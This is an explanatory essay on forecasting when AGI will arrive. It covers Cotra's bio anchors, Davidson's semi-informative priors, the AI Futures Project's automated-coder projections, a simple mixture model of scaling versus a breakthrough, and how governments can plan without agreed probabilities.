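"Horizon" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better, which is not what METR measures. In next-word prediction this is clear at once, while in running a company it might take a year. Cotra's central guesses were that the network would use 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience and have 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If it needs one example per parameter and each example lasts 32 seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP, which is the central estimate for short horizons.

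Cotra also treated the absence of transformative AI as evidence. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, had cost about $1 million to train. If transformative AI needed only slightly more compute, some company would probably have built it already, so she cut off the low end of every estimate. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability this way, which is one reason for its low weight.

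Nearly all of the probability in the table is on scaling. Cotra gave a 90% chance that the methods of 2020 would be enough with no more compute than evolution used. If they needed more than that, the model assumes no transformative AI this century. She thought a forecaster could defend 25% for this case, but not 50%. The model includes new ideas only as a smooth yearly gain in efficiency, so it cannot produce a jump. Cotra accepted that this probably makes the model too pessimistic about later dates, because researchers would have had decades to find another method.

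The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median estimate from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had concluded that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that the scaling assumption held up well and that the late dates came mostly from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she had assumed. She had based the 1.3 figure largely on a study of image-recognition programs, and had warned that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

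In a simplified calculation, the growth rate of compute affects the forecast more than the choice of anchor does, although the anchors attracted much of the criticism. The medium-horizon estimate is about 300 billion times GPT-3's compute. Compute would reach that level in 21 years (2041) if it grew 3.6-fold a year, or in 11 years (2031) if it grew 10.7-fold. Switching to the long-horizon estimate, which is over 300 times larger, adds only two and a half years at the faster rate.

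The analyst John Crox found much the same when he corrected a 2023 successor to Cotra's model that also accounts for AI speeding up its own development. According to Astral Codex Ten, the new growth rates moved its forecast from 2043 to 2030. AGI has not arrived, so nobody knows yet whether 2030 is more accurate than 2050. The faster growth also depends on spending that will probably have to slow between 2028 and 2030.

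### Counting failed years

A colleague of Cotra's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy left the method out altogether. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Once a year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI. If *f* is the chance that the very first year would succeed and *n* is the number of failed years since, then

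chance of AGI next year = 1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

Davidson's central value for *f* is 1/300. After 70 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2026, the chance for the next year is 1 / (300 + 70), or 0.27%. The chance over the next ten years is 10 / (369 + 10), or about 2.6%. The 70 failures have lowered the yearly chance by less than a fifth, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 70 years passing without it. Scott Alexander's waiting-time rule for paradigms has the same form, with nine years in place of 369.

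The choice of *f* is mostly a judgement. An older rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats every possible rate of success as equally likely at the start, amounts to setting *f* at 1/2. That would have given the founders of AI even odds of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance of succeeding within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson looked instead at 11 ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to develop. The median wait was 75 years, which is evidence against a very small *f*, but inventions that transform most kinds of work are much rarer, which suggests *f* isn't large either. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and called all these arguments fairly weak.

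The chance of AGI is higher if we count increases in compute rather than years. Suppose the compute used for the largest AI systems doubled every two years until 2010 and twice a year since then, which is roughly what happened. That makes 27 doublings before 2010 and 32 after. A doubling originally took two years, so we can give the first one the same chance of producing AGI as two years of work, about 1/150. After 59 doublings without AGI, the chance for the next one is 1 / (150 + 59), or about 0.5%. Compute now doubles twice a year, so the chance of AGI next year is nearly 1%, more than three times the estimate from counting years. The chance over the next ten years is about 9%.

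Davidson's own calculations show the same effect. He got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 from counting years, 8% from counting researchers' total years of work, and 15% from counting compute. He gave each version a weight of 30% and reserved 10% for AGI being impossible, for an overall chance of about 8%.

Counting compute favours the scaling route because it treats every expansion of the data centres as another chance of success. The advantage shrinks when compute grows more slowly. If compute keeps doubling twice a year until 2030 and once a year afterwards, the ten-year chance in the example falls from 9% to 6%.

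Davidson also tried versions in which AGI requires several advances in a row. These gave AGI a much lower chance of arriving in the early years, but after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's. These versions leave open how many of the steps researchers have already taken, so only one might remain. Even if AGI needs several breakthroughs, then, it isn't necessarily far away.

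The main weakness of this approach is that it ignores how good AI already is. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because existing systems were far from AGI. Now that AI can complete some software tasks that take people a week, the omission more likely makes his figures too low. His result is still a useful starting point. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 should be able to explain which evidence raised her estimate from a few per cent.

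### Projecting effective compute to a threshold

The AI Futures Project relies on the evidence that Davidson left out. Its model projects effective compute and estimates how much of it a company would need to have an automated coder. It then simulates how much faster research would go as AI does more of it.

The original version used METR's time horizon to set that level. The 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. In the same month, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he now required a horizon of one year of work, about 2,000 hours. That is 9.4 doublings away, which would take until mid-2029 at four months each. But some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. If each takes 10% less, the horizon would reach one year in spring 2028 and any length, even a thousand years, by August 2029.

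This sensitivity was one reason the project looked for other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. If AI makes them twice as fast, the speed-up is 2 and the gain over working without AI is 1. The simplest version assumes that this gain grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months and the speed-up of an automated coder at 20. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

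The evidence for these numbers is mixed. Kokotajlo had three estimates of the present speed-up. METR's trial found between 1.04 and 1.2, which was probably too low, a private estimate gave 1.7 for AI research as a whole, and Anthropic's staff said 4 in a survey. The doubling time comes mainly from staff surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If those reports are taken literally, the gain doubled every two months. Correcting for one unusually strong model lengthens the doubling time to three and a half months, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

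The project also has a version based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the thresholds for all three, and each method extrapolates the same few years of rapid growth. If that growth ends, all three dates will be too early.

In August the project added a step in which a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The simple version still does not include a new learning method, or a stall that only a new method could end. Forecasters can allow for a stall by using wider ranges, but they disagree about how wide. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an automated coder would be technically feasible by April 2030, while Eli Lifland gave a 90% chance by October 2070.

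### A mixture of two possibilities

None of these models gives separate weights to scaling and a breakthrough, but we can build a small one that does. Suppose that if today's methods are enough, there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2030, and that if AGI needs a new idea, the chance is 15%. Both numbers are invented, though the 15% is not arbitrary. Alexander's rule gives a 31% chance that something will replace the transformer within four years, and about half of that seems reasonable if the first replacement might not be good enough. If *w* is the probability that today's methods are enough, then

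chance of AGI by 2030 = *w* × 60% + (1 − *w*) × 15%

With equal weights, this comes to 37.5%. Each ten points of weight moved to scaling add 4.5 points.

The formula assumes that if scaling can reach AGI, nothing else will get there first. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this assumption in Cotra's model, arguing that people would be looking for new methods all along, so if deep learning could reach AGI only in the 2050s, something else would probably get there sooner. To include this, we can give a breakthrough the same 15% chance even if scaling is enough. The chance that both routes fail by 2030 is then 0.40 × 0.85, or 34%, so the chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 60% to 66% if today's methods are enough.

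| Probability that today's methods are enough | AGI by 2030, simple version | AGI by 2030, if a breakthrough can come first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 30% |
| 50% | 38% | 41% |
| 70% | 47% | 51% |

The last column may overstate the effect, because companies have less reason to look for a new method while the old one is working. But models produced by scaling might help to find a new method. If that raised the chance of a breakthrough by 2030 from 15% to 25%, the result at equal weights would rise from 41% to 47.5%. How well AI does research therefore matters even to someone who is sure that language models will never become AGI themselves.

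A forecaster can also use the mixture to update her weights later. In the simple version with equal weights, there is a 20% chance that today's methods are enough but AGI does not arrive by 2030, and a 42.5% chance that AGI needs a new idea and does not arrive by then. If 2030 passes without AGI, she should lower her weight on scaling from 50% to 20 / 62.5, or 32%. She should not drop it to zero, because she had allowed a 40% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2030 even if today's methods were enough.

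Secret development gets no weight of its own because it is not a separate method, but it adds the possibility that AGI already exists. If a forecaster gives this possibility a 2% chance, close to the estimate from the earlier examples of undisclosed models, her total at equal weights rises from 40.5% to about 42% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.405). If companies kept an AGI model private for a few months, the chance that the public knew of AGI by the end of 2030 would be slightly lower than the chance that it existed.

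### Which inputs rest on data

Some of the numbers in these models come from measurements and others from little more than opinion, but how much a number affects the result doesn't depend on how well anyone knows it.

| Input | Main basis | Effect of a plausible change |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of effective compute | Data, with a wide margin for software | From 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year: 2041 becomes 2031 |
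| Doubling time of the coding gain | Staff surveys, adjusted by judgement | From 3.6 to 10 months: late 2027 becomes early 2030 |
| Speed-up required for an automated coder | Judgement | From 20 to 32: three to four months later |
| Davidson's first-year chance | Judgement, helped by a few historical cases | From 1/1,000 to 1/100: 0.9% over ten years becomes 5.6% |
| Probability that today's methods are enough | Judgement | From 30% to 70%: 29% by 2030 becomes 47% |

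Cotra put most of her effort into the anchors, but the number she researched least turned out to matter most. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised her for using single values for such inputs instead of ranges, which made the model too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Astral Codex Ten says are now central. Her readers could have found the problem by varying one input at a time, as in the table. In today's AI Futures Model, the doubling time deserves the most attention, and it depends largely on what Anthropic's staff say about themselves.

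Surveys cannot settle the weight on scaling either. In the Cybernews survey, 19% of researchers thought current methods were enough for AGI and 26% thought they might be. A forecaster could justify a weight of 19% or 45%, depending on whether she counts the second group. In the simple mixture, those weights give a 24% or 35% chance of AGI by 2030. Forecasters can learn more about the weight from results that should differ under the two views, such as whether models get better at open-ended work as they get better at mathematics.

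### Room for routes nobody has listed

The mixture's 60% and 15% do not cover every possible future. The 15% assumes one new idea about as important as the transformer, but AGI might need several such ideas, a different kind of computer, or a detailed copy of a brain. Governments might also stop the work by treaty, or a war might destroy the chip factories.

Forecasters have usually assigned about 10% probability to possibilities they cannot describe. Cotra assigned 10% to needing more compute than any of her anchors, and Davidson assigned 10% to AGI being impossible, or 20% in his most cautious version. Past surprises suggest that this probability should not be tiny. Cotra's 2020 list did not include letting a model use more computation before it answers, which became a major source of progress four years later. Astral Codex Ten counts this as a real change in the trend, though too small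 to invalidate her model.

A forecaster should probably set aside at least 10% for unlisted futures, and Cotra's 25% is also reasonable. The choice makes little difference to near-term forecasts. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 in the unlisted futures, a 10% reserve lowers the equal-weights result from 41% to 37%, and a 25% reserve lowers it to 33%. The choice matters more for distant dates. Someone who treats the reserve as "not this century" can never give more than a 90% or 75% chance of AGI by 2100, however confident she is about everything else. It is better to give the unlisted futures their own dates, spread over a long period.

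### Decisions that do not need agreed weights

People who disagree about the weights can often agree on what to do. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on emergency plans and on protecting AI models from theft, and this would avoid $10 billion of losses if AGI arrived by 2030 but would otherwise be wasted. On average, the spending pays if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 10%. The mixtures with a possible breakthrough gave 30%, 41% and 51%, so supporters of all three should approve the plan. If it would avoid only $1.5 billion, the chance would have to be above 67%, and all three should reject it. The weights affect the decision only when the required chance is between 30% and 51%. If the plan would avoid $2.5 billion, for example, the required chance is 40%, so the forecaster who doubts scaling should reject it and the other two should approve it.

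Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without agreeing on how likely it is. They advise governments to look for plans that would survive shocks and to value flexibility more than fixed investments, because AI may develop faster than anyone expects. They also point out that different decisions depend on different evidence. A government can fund research whatever it believes about when AGI will arrive. Its security measures should depend on what AI systems can do, while programmes for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement.

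They would also like forecasters to ask more useful questions. A minister who hears that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 does not learn whether she could change that figure. She learns more from two forecasts, one assuming she restricts chip exports and one assuming she does not. The mixture can help with this, because restricting chips would lower the 60% a good deal but would hardly affect a new method that runs on a few gaming cards.

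Planners can also agree in advance on triggers, observations that would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that should cast doubt on longer timelines: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both may come soon. METR's 50% time horizon was about a working week in September 2026, and at the current pace it would reach two weeks around the end of the year. Anthropic rated Claude as already leading 26% of the company's AI research in August. But Naam estimated that the 80% time horizon on real tasks at OpenAI was only 16 minutes. Unless a government has chosen the test, the success rate and who will measure it, its officials could argue for years about whether AI has reached the trigger.

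The best triggers also help to tell the routes apart. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, describes a fast path and a slow one and lists public signs of the fast one. These signs include agents that work for hours without help, rising spending on data centres, progress on tasks without clear answers, and at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, preferably one that lets models learn continuously. On the fast path, nearly all of these should have appeared by 2026. The signs for agents and spending clearly have, but models still learn little from use and remain weak at judgement. This mixed result is evidence of rapid progress on well-defined work, but it leaves open whether AGI needs a new idea.

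A forecaster can work out beforehand how a trigger would change her numbers. Suppose she thinks models are three times as likely to learn continuously without a change of architecture if today's methods are enough for AGI than if they aren't. If she started with equal weights and then saw this happen, her weight on scaling would rise to 75%, and her chance of AGI by 2030 in the simple mixture would rise from 38% to 49%.

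Planning of this kind faces two serious objections. The first is that it can be vague. Almost any policy can be described as flexible, adaptive and robust, and a plan that suits every future may contain nothing that anyone could disagree with. Planners can answer this by stating what they will spend, what they will give up to pay for it, and what they will do when a trigger is met. For example, they could commit to starting a security programme within 30 days of a named test result, which is specific enough to criticise, instead of promising to "build adaptive capacity".

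The other objection is that extreme cases can determine which plan is chosen. Planners who distrust probabilities sometimes choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose someone adds a future in which AGI arrives next year and causes $10 trillion of damage unless the government spends $500 billion now. Planners following this rule would spend the money, however unlikely that future is, because it has the worst outcome. If someone else then added a future in which the spending itself causes a depression that does even more damage, the planners would decide against spending it.

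To avoid this, planners have to bring back some probabilities. On average, the $500 billion is worth spending only if the disaster has at least a 5% chance of happening without it. Most people can say whether the chance seems nearer 5% or one in a million, even if they can't defend an exact figure. A reasonable compromise is to test each plan against a range of weights, such as 30% to 70% on scaling. Planners would then consider a disaster outside that range only when someone can give a reason to think it likely enough to justify the cost.
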